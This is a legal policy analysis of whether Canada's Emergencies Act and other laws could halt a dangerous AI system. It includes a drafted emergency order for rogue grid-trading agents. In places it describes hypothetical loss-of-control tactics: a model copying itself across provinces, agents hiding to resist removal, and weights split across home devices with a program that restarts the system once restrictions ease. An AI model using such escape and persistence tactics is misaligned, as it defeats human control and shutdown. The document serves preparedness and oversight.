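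The provinces might still have weaker grounds to object in an AI crisis than they had in the pandemic. They run hospitals and public health services, and in 2020 they were already using their own emergency laws. A province would find it harder to claim that it could stop AI agents that were running in data centres outside its borders.

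## Which other laws and governments would have to fall short first?

Canada has no AI statute, so the federal government could satisfy the last-resort clause more easily to halt an AI system than it could in 2022, when police already had most of the powers they needed. The provinces would be a bigger obstacle, because the first branch of section 3 also requires that the situation exceed their capacity or authority, and a province can probably close a data centre on its own territory.

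The last-resort clause applies to all four kinds of emergency, so cabinet could not avoid it by calling a loss of control over an AI system an accident. The Federal Court of Appeal faulted the government's 2022 reasons for not explaining why existing laws would fail. In an AI crisis, officials would therefore need to record which powers they had considered and why those would not stop the system in time. The government told the court that "law of Canada" covers federal statutes, regulations and common law, so the record would also have to address court injunctions.

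### The missing AI statute

Canada has come closest to an AI statute with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in 2022. Section 17 would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using or offering it, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Technology companies had criticised AIDA as potentially more restrictive than the European Union's AI Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

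The government has not proposed a similar power since. Its June 2026 *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises new privacy and online safety laws, cooperation with leading AI companies on threats to national security, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tracks risks and evaluates models. None of these commitments would let an official stop an AI system. Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) predicts "no near-term return to AIDA", and the lawyers interviewed in Mach's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) expected several narrower laws instead.

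One of these is Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, it would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The bill had not passed by September, when BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026) reported that the commission could issue binding orders and fines of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue. A binding order might make a company change a chatbot or suspend it in Canada. Such an order would be poorly suited to the training run case, because a model in training has no users yet, and to the grid case, because the agents might be trading electricity rather than talking to the public.

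Ministers have put more emphasis on an international body. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said on 3 December that the world needed such a board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators and can't order a bank to do anything. A similar body would not give Canada a way to stop a model, so it would not weaken the government's case under the last-resort clause.

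### The new cyber security law

Bill C-8, which Parliament passed in June 2026, gives the government more power over telecommunications companies and imposes cyber security duties on operators of critical systems. A Government of Canada (2026) news release presents it as protection for essential services, and Mondaq's *Bill C-8 Passes House of Commons Following Substantive Amendments and Speaker's Ruling* lists the sectors as telecommunications, finance, energy and transport.

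The telecommunications powers could help cut off a model's network connection. As first introduced, the bill would have let the industry minister order a company to stop serving a specified person, and a House of Commons committee later added safeguards. But these powers are meant to protect the network. Digital Watch's *Canada enacts cybersecurity legislation to protect critical infrastructure* says they can be used to require action against threats "targeting telecommunications systems". That would include a model that spread through phone companies' equipment, but might not include one that attacked hospitals over an ordinary internet connection.

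The rules for critical systems mostly bind the potential victims of an attack. The government could direct a bank or pipeline company to protect its computers, but in the grid case it would want to give orders to the company running the agents. The rules also apply only in "federally regulated sectors" (Éloïse Gratton, *Canada's Bill C-8*, 2026), while provinces regulate most of the electricity system within their borders.

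When the bill received royal assent, its substantive provisions were still to come into force, on a later day that cabinet normally chooses. Ministers would find it hard to argue that they needed emergency powers if they had not yet brought the bill's ordinary powers into force.

### Police, intelligence agencies and the army

In the violent group case, criminal law would probably be enough. Police can arrest people for conspiring to commit murder and seize their computers under a warrant, much as the RCMP dealt with the armed group at Coutts. To use the Act, Cabinet would need a reason why arrests would not end the danger. It might have one if hundreds of unidentified users were getting the same help from a model and the supplier refused to withdraw the model.

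The grid case is harder for the police because there may have been no crime. Mischief and sabotage require a guilty mind, and a search warrant normally requires evidence of an offence. Officers might still get a warrant early on, while the evidence pointed to a deliberate attack. Seizing the servers would then stop whatever was running on them.

Section 12.1 of the CSIS Act lets CSIS take proportionate measures to reduce a threat to the security of Canada. With a warrant from a Federal Court judge, these can include disrupting communications or equipment. A public order emergency depends on the same definition of a threat. If an AI system's use met that definition, CSIS could therefore ask for a warrant to disrupt it, and cabinet would have to explain why that would not work before declaring a public order emergency. One good reason might be that the model was running in too many places.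 Cabinet would not have to give this explanation to declare a public welfare emergency over a pure accident, since CSIS has no power to disrupt one.

For a foreign model, cabinet would also have to consider whether the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, could act. With a minister's authorisation, the agency can disrupt computer systems abroad that foreign states, groups or individuals are using against Canada. The law bars it from directing these operations at Canadians or infrastructure in Canada. Disruption might fail if the operator could quickly move the model to other servers.

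Export controls are easier to rule out. Cabinet can add goods and technology to the list of exports that need a permit, which might keep a finished model or specialised chips in Canada. That would not stop a training run whose computers and results stayed in the country, or stop Canadians from using a foreign model over the internet.

The army could secure a building or lend technical staff to the police, but the police need a law to enforce, and training a model doesn't break any. Cabinet should say this in its official reasons, because the appeal judges faulted the government for not explaining why cabinet rejected using the army in 2022.

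### Could a court stop a training run?

An injunction is the most serious alternative in the training run case. An attorney general could ask a superior court to forbid the run as a threatened public nuisance, and a judge can hear an urgent request within a day or so. But Ontario courts granted their 2022 injunctions against horns that were already sounding and a blockade that had already closed a bridge. A judge normally wants strong evidence that a harm is likely and imminent before granting an injunction to prevent it.

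A government with that evidence would have a fair chance of getting its injunction, and then it would not need the Emergencies Act. With weaker evidence, it might lose in court but still have reasonable grounds to declare an emergency, because that standard is lower. Losing would help show that the ordinary law was inadequate, but it would also put a judge's doubts about the danger on the public record just before cabinet had to declare that the danger was real.

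### Why a new AI law would make the Emergencies Act harder to use

The appeal judges concluded that Ottawa's police had enough legal powers during the convoy protests but too few officers. In the training run case, the problem would be a lack of legal power, because police cannot stop a lawful computation, however many officers they have. The absence of a statute for halting the run is the strongest part of the government's case for using the Act.

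If Parliament revived AIDA's section 17 and extended it to training, cabinet would have to show that the new power was inadequate before using the Emergencies Act. That is a poor reason to put off legislating, even though it seems perverse that a government that prepares less has easier access to emergency powers. An ordinary statute could set a lower threshold than section 3 of the Emergencies Act, require developers to hand over test results before a crisis, and keep a dangerous system switched off for more than thirty days. Losing access to the Act would matter only where the new law was slower or weaker than an emergency order.

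If Parliament created a regulator that could only impose fines, someone challenging an emergency declaration could argue that Parliament had already chosen how to deal with dangerous AI. The government would have a good reply, because the appeal judges accepted that an effective law must work in time, and a fine paid next year would not stop a model tonight. A power to stop a system after ten days' notice would make the government's case harder, since cabinet would have to prove that the danger could not wait ten days. Parliament could avoid this problem by allowing interim orders that take effect the same day.

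A challenger might also argue that ministers should not benefit from a gap they chose to leave. The wording of section 3 weighs against this, because the test is whether another law can deal with the situation, not why no such law exists. Ministers' own statements could hurt their case more than this argument would. Asked in September whether AI posed an existential risk, Solomon replied that "we've already taken a lot of action", according to The Canadian Press, and lawyers opposing a declaration would certainly quote him.

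### Could a province close the data centre?

A gap in provincial law does not help the federal government in the same way. The government itself said in the litigation that a province's "authority" means its legislative power. A province without an AI law therefore still has the authority to deal with a data centre if its legislature could pass such a law, and provinces have broad constitutional powers over property, local business and electricity. The federal framework for data centres only asks companies to follow its guidelines, but BetaKit reports that Solomon said provincial regulators could make rules with "more legislative teeth". Ottawa released the framework amid local complaints about noise, electricity and water use, which Global News describes in *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows*.

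The provinces' emergency laws are also broader than the federal one. Ontario's Emergency Management and Civil Protection Act, as it stood during the 2022 protests, covered dangers from "an act whether intentional or otherwise", so nobody would have had to decide whether AI agents can have a purpose. It applied to present and impending dangers, and it let the provincial cabinet close any place, including a private business. Quebec's civil protection law lets the province close establishments in a declared emergency. Alberta's Emergency Management Act lets the government enter buildings without a warrant and use private property to combat an emergency, which is probably enough to shut down a data centre.

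Cutting the power would be less reliable than ordering the building closed, and less simple. Quebec owns Hydro-Québec, which supplies most of the province's electricity, so it could arrange a disconnection fairly easily. Ontario and Alberta have grid operators that can have large customers disconnected, but these powers exist to keep the grid stable, not to stop a dangerous AI model. Large data centres also have backup generators.

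These three provinces matter most because Canada's main clusters of large data centres are around Toronto and Montreal, and Alberta has attracted some of the biggest proposals. The backers of one Alberta project, Wonder Valley, near Grande Prairie, announced it at 7.5 gigawatts. British Columbia also has AI data centres, including in Kamloops. But the federal strategy calls Canada's computing capacity "nascent" and says that Canadian organisations rely on foreign providers. A model that is doing harm in Canada may well be running where no province can reach it, which would make the government's case on this point much stronger.

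A province might say that it could not judge whether a model running in Canada was dangerous. That might not be enough to justify a federal emergency, because ordinary federal help counts as part of a province's capacity. The government took that position in 1987 when discussing public welfare emergencies, the kind that best fits the grid case. If Ontario needed the AI Safety Institute's test results before closing a site, federal officials could send them. Showing that the model was running in several provinces would not be enough either, because the appeal judges rejected the idea that crossing a border satisfies the test. Cabinet would need evidence that the provinces could not close the sites together in time, for example because the model was copying itself from one province to another within minutes.

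A province might also be able to act but refuse to. Suppose Alberta's government thought the fears exaggerated and wanted to keep a data centre that had brought in investment. Under the appeal ruling, that refusal would not satisfy the first branch of section 3, so Cabinet would have to rely on the second. This rule is sensible for policing protests, where the province's own residents bear most of the consequences, but much less so if one province's decision could endanger the whole country.

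Section 25(3) gives a province something close to a veto over a public order emergency whose effects stay within its borders. This depends on where the effects are felt, so Quebec would not have this power if AI agents running in a Quebec data centre blacked out Toronto. It might have it if the blackout were in Quebec itself, because the province's grid runs separately from its neighbours' and the damage could stop at the border.

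In the training run case, there are no effects yet, so a province could argue that all that exists is a building on its territory. The federal government could answer that it is calling the situation an emergency because the feared effects would be national. The federal argument seems better, but no court has considered the question.

### Can a permanent danger be a temporary situation?

Section 3 covers only situations "of a temporary nature". When Bud Bradley, a parliamentary secretary, explained the definition to the House of Commons in 1988, he listed "the temporary character of the abnormal situation" as one of its four elements. The situation itself therefore has to be one that will end, and Cabinet could not meet this requirement just by making short orders.

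A thirty-day pause may be too short for AI, because a danger may last as long as the model does. The pause would not make an unsafe model safe, and once people have copied a finished model's files, there may be no practical way to recall every copy.

The government's best answer is that a crisis can be temporary even if its cause persists. The Act lists disease among the causes of a public welfare emergency, and a virus may circulate for decades after the worst of an epidemic is over. In the grid case, the crisis is the blackout, which would end once engineers had restored power and shut the agents out, even if copies of the model remained on a server somewhere.

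A temporary situation can also last for years. Section 3 is based on a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court upheld wage and price controls as an emergency measure, even though Parliament had designed them to last about three years.

The training run case is harder because there is no blackout to repair. Cabinet could define the situation as the period between discovering the danger and dealing with it properly, such as the weeks that evaluators need to test a partly trained model or that Parliament needs to pass a law. This would be a reasonable argument for a first declaration. By the third renewal, ministers would seem to be using emergency orders to regulate an industry, which Parliament can do with its ordinary powers, including its power over criminal law. A proclamation would be easier to defend if it named the event that would end the emergency than if it cited the dangers of advanced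 AI in general.

### The training run case under section 3

Suppose a developer is about to start a months-long training run at a single site in Ontario, and officials fear that the finished model will escape control. Even if the danger fit one of the Act's four kinds of emergency, most parts of the section 3 test would be hard to meet.

| Requirement | Would the case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Urgent | Doubtful on the first day of a long run. Stronger if tests suggest that the model will become dangerous within days. |
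| Critical | Doubtful while everything is working normally. |
| Temporary | Possibly, if cabinet can name an event that will end the danger. |
| Serious danger to lives, health or safety | Only with credible evidence that an escape is likely and would hurt people. |
| Beyond a province's capacity or authority | Probably not. Ontario could close the site. |
| No other law can deal with it effectively | Probably, if a court has refused an injunction or could not decide in time. |

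Under the second branch, cabinet would not have to meet the requirements about public safety and provincial capacity, but it would need evidence of something like a foreign intelligence service preparing to steal the model and use it against government networks. An ordinary accident, however deadly, would not obviously threaten Canada's sovereignty or territory.

The case for using the Act could be much stronger later in the same run. Suppose monitors found that the partly trained model had copied itself from the Ontario site to data centres in Quebec and Alberta and was still spreading. The danger would be urgent, and closing the original site would no longer end it. If the three provinces then told the federal government that they could not shut down all the copies in time, cabinet would have the provincial support it mostly lacked in 2022, but it would be acting after the model had escaped.

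## What could an emergency order to halt AI require, and of whom?

Once cabinet had lawfully declared an emergency, it could order cloud companies, data centres, utilities, network operators and payment firms in Canada to cut off a particular AI system within hours. The most useful power, prohibiting the use of specified property, comes with a public order emergency, but an AI accident better fits a public welfare emergency, in which cabinet's power to order a cutoff would be less firm. An order could do much less about a model run in the United States, where most of the world's AI computers are.

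Cabinet has used these powers only against protesters, so how they would apply to computers must be inferred from the wording of the Act and the 2022 orders.

### The powers that come with each kind of emergency

The table lists the powers most relevant to halting AI in the Government of Canada's text of the Act.

| Kind of emergency | Lasts | Most relevant powers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare (section 8) | 90 days | Requisitioning, using or disposing of property; directing people to render essential services; regulating the distribution of essential goods, services and resources | No express power to prohibit an owner's use of property |
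| Public order (section 19) | 30 days | Regulating or prohibiting the use of specified property; taking control of public utilities and services; directing people to render essential services | No general power to requisition property |
| International (section 30) | 60 days | Controlling a specified industry or service, including its equipment and facilities; appropriating or controlling property; directing people to render essential services | No orders for the purpose of controlling the communication of information |
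| War (section 40) | 120 days | Almost any order that cabinet reasonably believes is "necessary or advisable" | Available only in an armed conflict |

Each time limit also applies to renewals. Cabinet could keep a system offline for 90 days with one public welfare declaration. To do the same under a public order declaration, it would need two renewals, each with provincial consultations, a review of every order and a vote in Parliament. Renewal makes it easier for Parliament to end the halt. In the first period, both Houses must agree to cancel an individual order, but when cabinet asks them to confirm a renewal, either House can revoke an order by striking it from the motion. So the Senate alone could end the halt and leave the other emergency measures in force.

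All four kinds carry the same maximum penalties that protesters faced in 2022. A $5,000 fine would hardly affect a large company. The threat of prison might influence its executives and engineers, but a cabinet that expected resistance would want officers to switch the machines off. The 2022 Regulations let any peace officer take "the necessary measures" to ensure compliance. But outside a war emergency, a declaration gives cabinet no control over provincial or municipal police, or over the RCMP where it polices under contract with a province. If a data centre operator in Toronto refused to comply, ministers would have to send RCMP officers who work for the federal government or ask the local police to help.

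### Which wording reaches a data centre?

A ban on the use of specified property fits best. Cabinet could name a building, a group of servers or one customer's rented machines and forbid anyone to run the AI system on them. The owner would keep the property, and other work in the building could continue. In 2022 cabinet read this power broadly. The preamble to the Economic Order, as published by the Government of Canada, describes the Order's contents as "measures with respect to property", but the Order did not list any particular property. A court could demand more precision next time, since the word "specified" suggests that an order must identify the property it covers.

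In a public welfare emergency, cabinet might have to requisition the servers instead and leave them off. That would achieve the halt, but officials would become responsible for machines they might not know how to run and for the data of every other customer on them. Section 8 also allows orders about the "use" of property, and government lawyers would argue that this includes forbidding a use. The argument is plausible, but section 19 expressly allows the "regulation or prohibition" of the use of property, while section 8 applies those words only to travel. A judge might conclude that "use" in section 8 means only use by the government.

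Cabinet can direct people to render essential services in any of these emergencies, provided they are competent to do the work. This power suits orders to do something, such as having a cloud company's engineers trace a program or a utility disconnect a customer. It suits orders to stop less well, because a company that switches off its own model is not obviously rendering a service to anyone. However, the 2022 proclamation used the term very broadly, counting financial firms' duty to check whether they held protesters' property as an essential service. On that reading, a cloud company that searched its own accounts for a dangerous program would also be rendering an essential service.

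The power over essential resources could be useful in the grid case. Electricity would be scarce, so diverting it from a data centre to hospitals would be a normal use of section 8, and the agents running there would stop when its backup generators ran out of fuel. If electricity were plentiful, the same order would look like a pretext for stopping the agents.

Of the emergencies short of war, an international emergency has the most broadly worded powers. Cabinet could name cloud computing or AI development as an industry and control its use of equipment, which could cover every large training run in the country. However, the restriction on controlling information might limit orders about a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer told not to publish this computer file could object that cabinet was suppressing information. The government would reply that the restriction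 depends on an order's purpose, and that this order was meant to stop an attack. That reply is stronger for a model that is breaking into hospital computers than for one that is dangerous because of what it tells people.

None of the three lists contains a general power to make a company answer questions. Section 30 of Canada's Emergencies Act allows inquiries only into matters such as defence contracts, hoarding and fraud in scarce commodities. To get a developer's test results, cabinet would have to treat handing them over as an essential service or rely on the developer's cooperation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has called for emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies as well as to direct them, according to a summary of its report by the law firm Burges Salmon.

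Cabinet also cannot choose a type of emergency because it carries the best powers. In the grid case, it would probably have to rely on section 8, which gives no clear power to ban the use of property.

Geography might also limit an order. When a public welfare or public order declaration covers only part of Canada, cabinet can use its powers only "with respect to that area", and the area depends on where the emergency's effects occur. If AI agents in a Quebec data centre caused a blackout in Toronto, a declaration for Ontario might not cover the servers. The government could argue that an order to the Quebec operator is "with respect to" Ontario because it protects people there, but that is a strained reading. A declaration for the whole country would avoid the problem but might repeat the overstatement that the Federal Court found in the 2022 proclamation. International and war emergencies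 have no such limit.

### What a halt needs in practice

Engineers have to find a system before anyone can switch it off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls the shutdown itself relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, shutdown may not be feasible, and the paper lists switching off parts of the electrical grid among the options for further research.

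Ministers would also have to decide when to act, with little guidance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

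*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for the response itself. It ranks the infrastructure that an AI system depends on roughly by how much harm a shutdown would do to everyone else, from data centres (the least) through networks, robots and factories to the power supply (the most). The mildest class of response can go as far as disrupting one data centre. The next includes closing whole cloud regions or cutting networks, and the most severe involves shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which would almost certainly cause catastrophic harm. Gruetzemacher thinks a response that goes beyond one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three, because by then the system would probably be running in many places.

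The plan also separates accidents from adversaries. For accidents, such as trading programs that react to one another too fast for people to intervene, it recommends circuit breakers, which cut systems off automatically and reset quickly. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, it recommends escalating in steps and keeping each step in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. The legal categories do not match this distinction. The grid case may be an accident in law because no person intended it, yet the agents might still hide or copy themselves when engineers tried to remove them. Cabinet would then have to issue orders designed for an adversary under a proclamation that called the blackout an accident.

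After containing an AI system, officials would also need to remove every copy before restoring the servers. If a copy survives, Gruetzemacher argues, they would have to start over. One of the paper's examples is a system that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. The program restarts the system when reports suggest that the restrictions are easing. This scenario is speculative and would require an unusually capable system, but the same problem arises in ordinary computer intrusions, where an attacker who keeps one working password can return.

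### A worked order for the grid case

Suppose a company has deployed AI agents to trade electricity, and they have shut down part of the grid in Ontario and Quebec. They run on rented servers in a data centre near Toronto, and the company cannot stop them. Cabinet has declared a public welfare emergency covering both provinces. In plain words, its order might be:

1. This order applies to the company's trading agents and any copies of them. A schedule lists their cloud accounts, network addresses and login credentials, and the digital fingerprints of their program files.
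2. The cloud provider must suspend the listed accounts within one hour and preserve their memory and logs. It must search its other accounts for the same fingerprints and credentials, without reading customers' files for any other purpose.
3. If the provider cannot isolate the agents in that hour, the data centre operator must disconnect the racks of servers that hold them and hand those racks over to the federal government.
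4. The power utilities must cancel every credential the agents have used and restore supply under manual control. They may cut power to the whole data centre only if a minister directs it in writing, after the operator has identified any hospital or emergency service that relies on the building.
5. Network operators must block traffic between the listed addresses and the electricity system.
6. Payment firms must refuse payments from the company's listed accounts to sellers of computing services. They must let wages and all other payments through.
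7. Every six hours, each firm must tell the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a federal technical agency, what it has found and done. It may report technical details of the agents and the names of the account holders, but nothing else about customers. Nobody may use the reports to prosecute a customer without a court's permission.
8. The minister may add an account to the schedule only with written evidence linking it to the agents.
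9. A firm that suspends a customer must immediately tell the customer why and how to object. An independent reviewer must decide the objection within 24 hours.
10. The restrictions on an account end when the Centre confirms that the agents are gone and cannot log in again. The whole order ends after 14 days unless cabinet makes a new one.

Each instruction needs a basis in section 8 of the Act. Searching accounts and cancelling credentials could plausibly count as essential services, and taking the racks is a requisition. The instructions to the utilities could also rest on the powers to regulate the distribution of essential resources and to restore damaged works. Suspending the accounts has a somewhat weaker legal basis, because it comes close to banning the use of property. If a court rejected the suspension, the government would have to requisition the machines instead.

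The instruction to payment firms is the weakest. Section 8 does not mention financial services, so cabinet would have to treat the company's money as property whose "use or disposition" it may control. Cabinet must also have reasonable grounds to believe each order is necessary, and stopping payments would help only if the agents were buying more computing power. Agents using stolen accounts would not need the company's money. If the logs showed no purchases of computing power, cabinet should leave out paragraph 6.

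The draft has no immunity clause because the Act already provides some protection. Under section 47, nobody can sue a person for damages over services provided in good faith under an emergency order, though the government remains liable. A network operator that blocked a hospital's address by mistake would be protected, and the hospital could sue the government. It is less certain that a payment firm "provides services" by refusing a payment, so cabinet might add an express immunity to the paragraph on payments.

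### From banks to cloud companies

The draft's basic method comes from the Economic Order, which required financial firms to stop dealing with designated persons instead of requiring protesters to hand over their money. Such an order works quickly because the recipients are identifiable companies with staff on duty. The 2022 orders took effect on the day the government registered them. Officials could also phone a cloud provider and confirm the request in writing later, as the Regulations allowed with tow-truck operators.

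The number of companies to contact is also manageable. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If ownership in Canada is similarly concentrated, officials could contact the main owners in a morning. That would still leave out smaller providers and any company that runs its agents on its own machines.

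Suspending an AI model is harder than freezing a bank account, however, because a model can be copied. When a bank freezes $15,000, the customer cannot spend that money from another account, but if a cloud provider suspends one copy of a model, another copy elsewhere works just as well. An order to halt a dangerous model could therefore fail even if authorities found most of the copies, whereas freezing most of the protesters' money was a partial success.

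A cloud provider may also know less than a bank about what it is looking for. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and in 2022 the police could match licence plates to names. A cloud provider usually knows who pays for a server but may not know what the server is doing, and a customer can encrypt its files or lie about its work. Fingerprints can identify only unaltered files, because changing a single character changes the fingerprint. Logs can also contain faked records, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

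Shutting down shared machines can hurt people with no connection to the agents. In 2022, spouses who lost access to joint accounts suffered hardship. Shutting down a cloud region could affect many more people, because it may hold the records of clinics, courts and payroll companies. The draft therefore begins with individual accounts and leaves the building's power until last.

This is also why the draft should not copy the definition of a designated person. If cabinet told providers to cut off "anyone running dangerous agents" and protected them from lawsuits, providers would have good reason to suspend doubtful customers, as banks had in 2022. A schedule of accounts leaves that judgment to officials, who can be made to explain it, but this is slower. If the agents were opening new accounts every few minutes, requiring written evidence for each addition would take too long, and cabinet might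 have to let providers suspend exact matches on their own and report them afterwards.

### What the Charter rulings would change

The Federal Court of Appeal's findings on expression and on searches are relevant to AI, although they concerned placards and bank records.

People use AI models to write, translate and make images, so a court could well treat the withdrawal of a popular model as a limit on its users' expression. Suspending one company's trading agents would raise few such concerns. An order against every large model in Canada would restrict many people because of what others had done, as the 2022 ban did when it kept people from attending protests where others had parked trucks. Before withdrawing a chatbot that was helping people make weapons, cabinet should ask whether the company could block the dangerous requests and keep the rest of the service running. If the company replied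 that its filters had already failed, that would be good evidence for a wider order.

Privacy could be a bigger problem than it was in 2022. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more about a person's illnesses, debts and marriage than a list of transactions can. Investigators would be tempted to ask for every conversation, especially in the violent group case, where the conversations might contain the plot. The draft limits reports to what engineers need to find the agents, and it bars the use of those reports in prosecutions unless a court agrees. Police who wanted the conversations themselves could apply for a warrant. These limits would address some of the court's objections to the Economic Order, though a judge might still want someone independent to approve the searches beforehand.

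A route of appeal, which the Economic Order lacked, would place very little burden on the government. An automated search will sometimes match the wrong program, and the customer may be the only person able to explain the mistake. A reviewer could examine urgent suspensions after they took effect, so an objection would not keep a dangerous system running.

### Who pays for a shutdown?

The Act's duty to compensate could make a broad halt very expensive. Closing a cloud region for a week could stop thousands of businesses, while disconnecting three racks might affect a handful of customers. Section 48 covers "any person" who suffers loss and does not exclude people at fault, so even the company that deployed the agents could apply for compensation.

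Cabinet can limit the cost of compensation to some extent. It can make regulations that set maximum payments and eligibility criteria, and the criteria might exclude a company whose carelessness caused the emergency. Applicants who accept compensation must give up their right to sue the government over the emergency measures. They can appeal the amount to an assessor, a Federal Court judge who may award more than the maximum. After paying, the government takes over the recipient's right to sue anyone else responsible for the loss. It could therefore compensate others who used the same data centre as the agents, then try to recover the money from the agents' owner, if those users had a valid claim against the owner and the owner could pay.

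A revocation by Parliament would end the firms' duties at once, even if engineers had not finished removing the agents. The cloud provider could keep the accounts suspended under its own terms of service, but it would no longer have to, and it would lose its protection from lawsuits over anything it did afterwards.

### What officials would have to prepare beforehand

Cabinet can make orders under the Act only while a declaration is in force, so it cannot use the Act to make data centres install equipment or practise a shutdown beforehand. It therefore cannot use the Act to require the circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents, which must be in place before anything goes wrong. If an operator has no way to isolate one customer without affecting the others, it could not comply with an order to do so within an hour.

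Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. Operators would have to prepare by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure line to the minister and holding regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and act to prevent another before reopening. Ministers would report to Parliament within seven days. If they closed premises or switched systems off because an operator had broken the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

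Other countries have made more general preparations. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). In the United States, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) ran an exercise four times in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyber attack by rogue AI agents. Canada could hold a similar exercise with its main cloud providers and utilities without any new law. It could also draft an order in advance, leaving the technical schedule blank.

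### What could Canada do about a model run in the United States?

Canada hosts very little of the world's AI computing power. *State of AI in Canada* puts its share at about 0.7 per cent in late 2023, the lowest in the G7. The industry has grown quickly since then, but newer estimates leave room for only a modest increase in Canada's share. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, attributes about 5 per cent to all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union combined. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A dangerous model is therefore much more likely to run there than in Canada.

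The Economic Order offers a partial way round this. It covered foreign banks only "in respect of their business in Canada", but the firms it covered had to stop dealing in protesters' property "wherever situated". Cabinet could similarly tell an American cloud company that does business in Canada to stop serving the agents from all its data centres, including those abroad. The company might comply to protect its Canadian business, or because it also wanted the agents gone.

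Canada would find it hard to enforce an emergency order against an American developer that refused to comply. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an injunction that required Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the injunction in the United States. A developer ordered to shut down a model in Virginia would probably seek the same protection, and Canadian police could not go there to switch the model off.

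Cabinet would have more control over the model's connections to Canada. It could order Canadian network operators to block the model's known addresses, utilities to cut remote access to their control systems, and payment firms to stop sending money to the model's operator. If the operator were a foreign government using the model to coerce Canada, declaring an international emergency would add explicit powers over cross-border finance and let cabinet authorise ministers to take diplomatic and economic action. Blocking would make an attack harder but might not end it, because agents can switch addresses or route their traffic through computers inside Canada. Blocking would be even less effective against a model whose weights anyone can download.

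In September 2026 the UK government rejected a "kill switch" for a similar reason, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). The objection is strong when the danger is worldwide, but weaker when the aim is to keep one model away from one country's hospitals for a few days. British ministers seem to have seen some value in national controls, since they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). In October the government proposed a clause that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

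Canada's Parliament could pass a law with the same reach, but it would face the same difficulty with a company with no staff or assets in the country. For a model in an American data centre, the quickest effective step would probably be to call the company and the US government, with the technical evidence ready to send. Emergency orders in Canada could limit the damage while officials waited for an answer.
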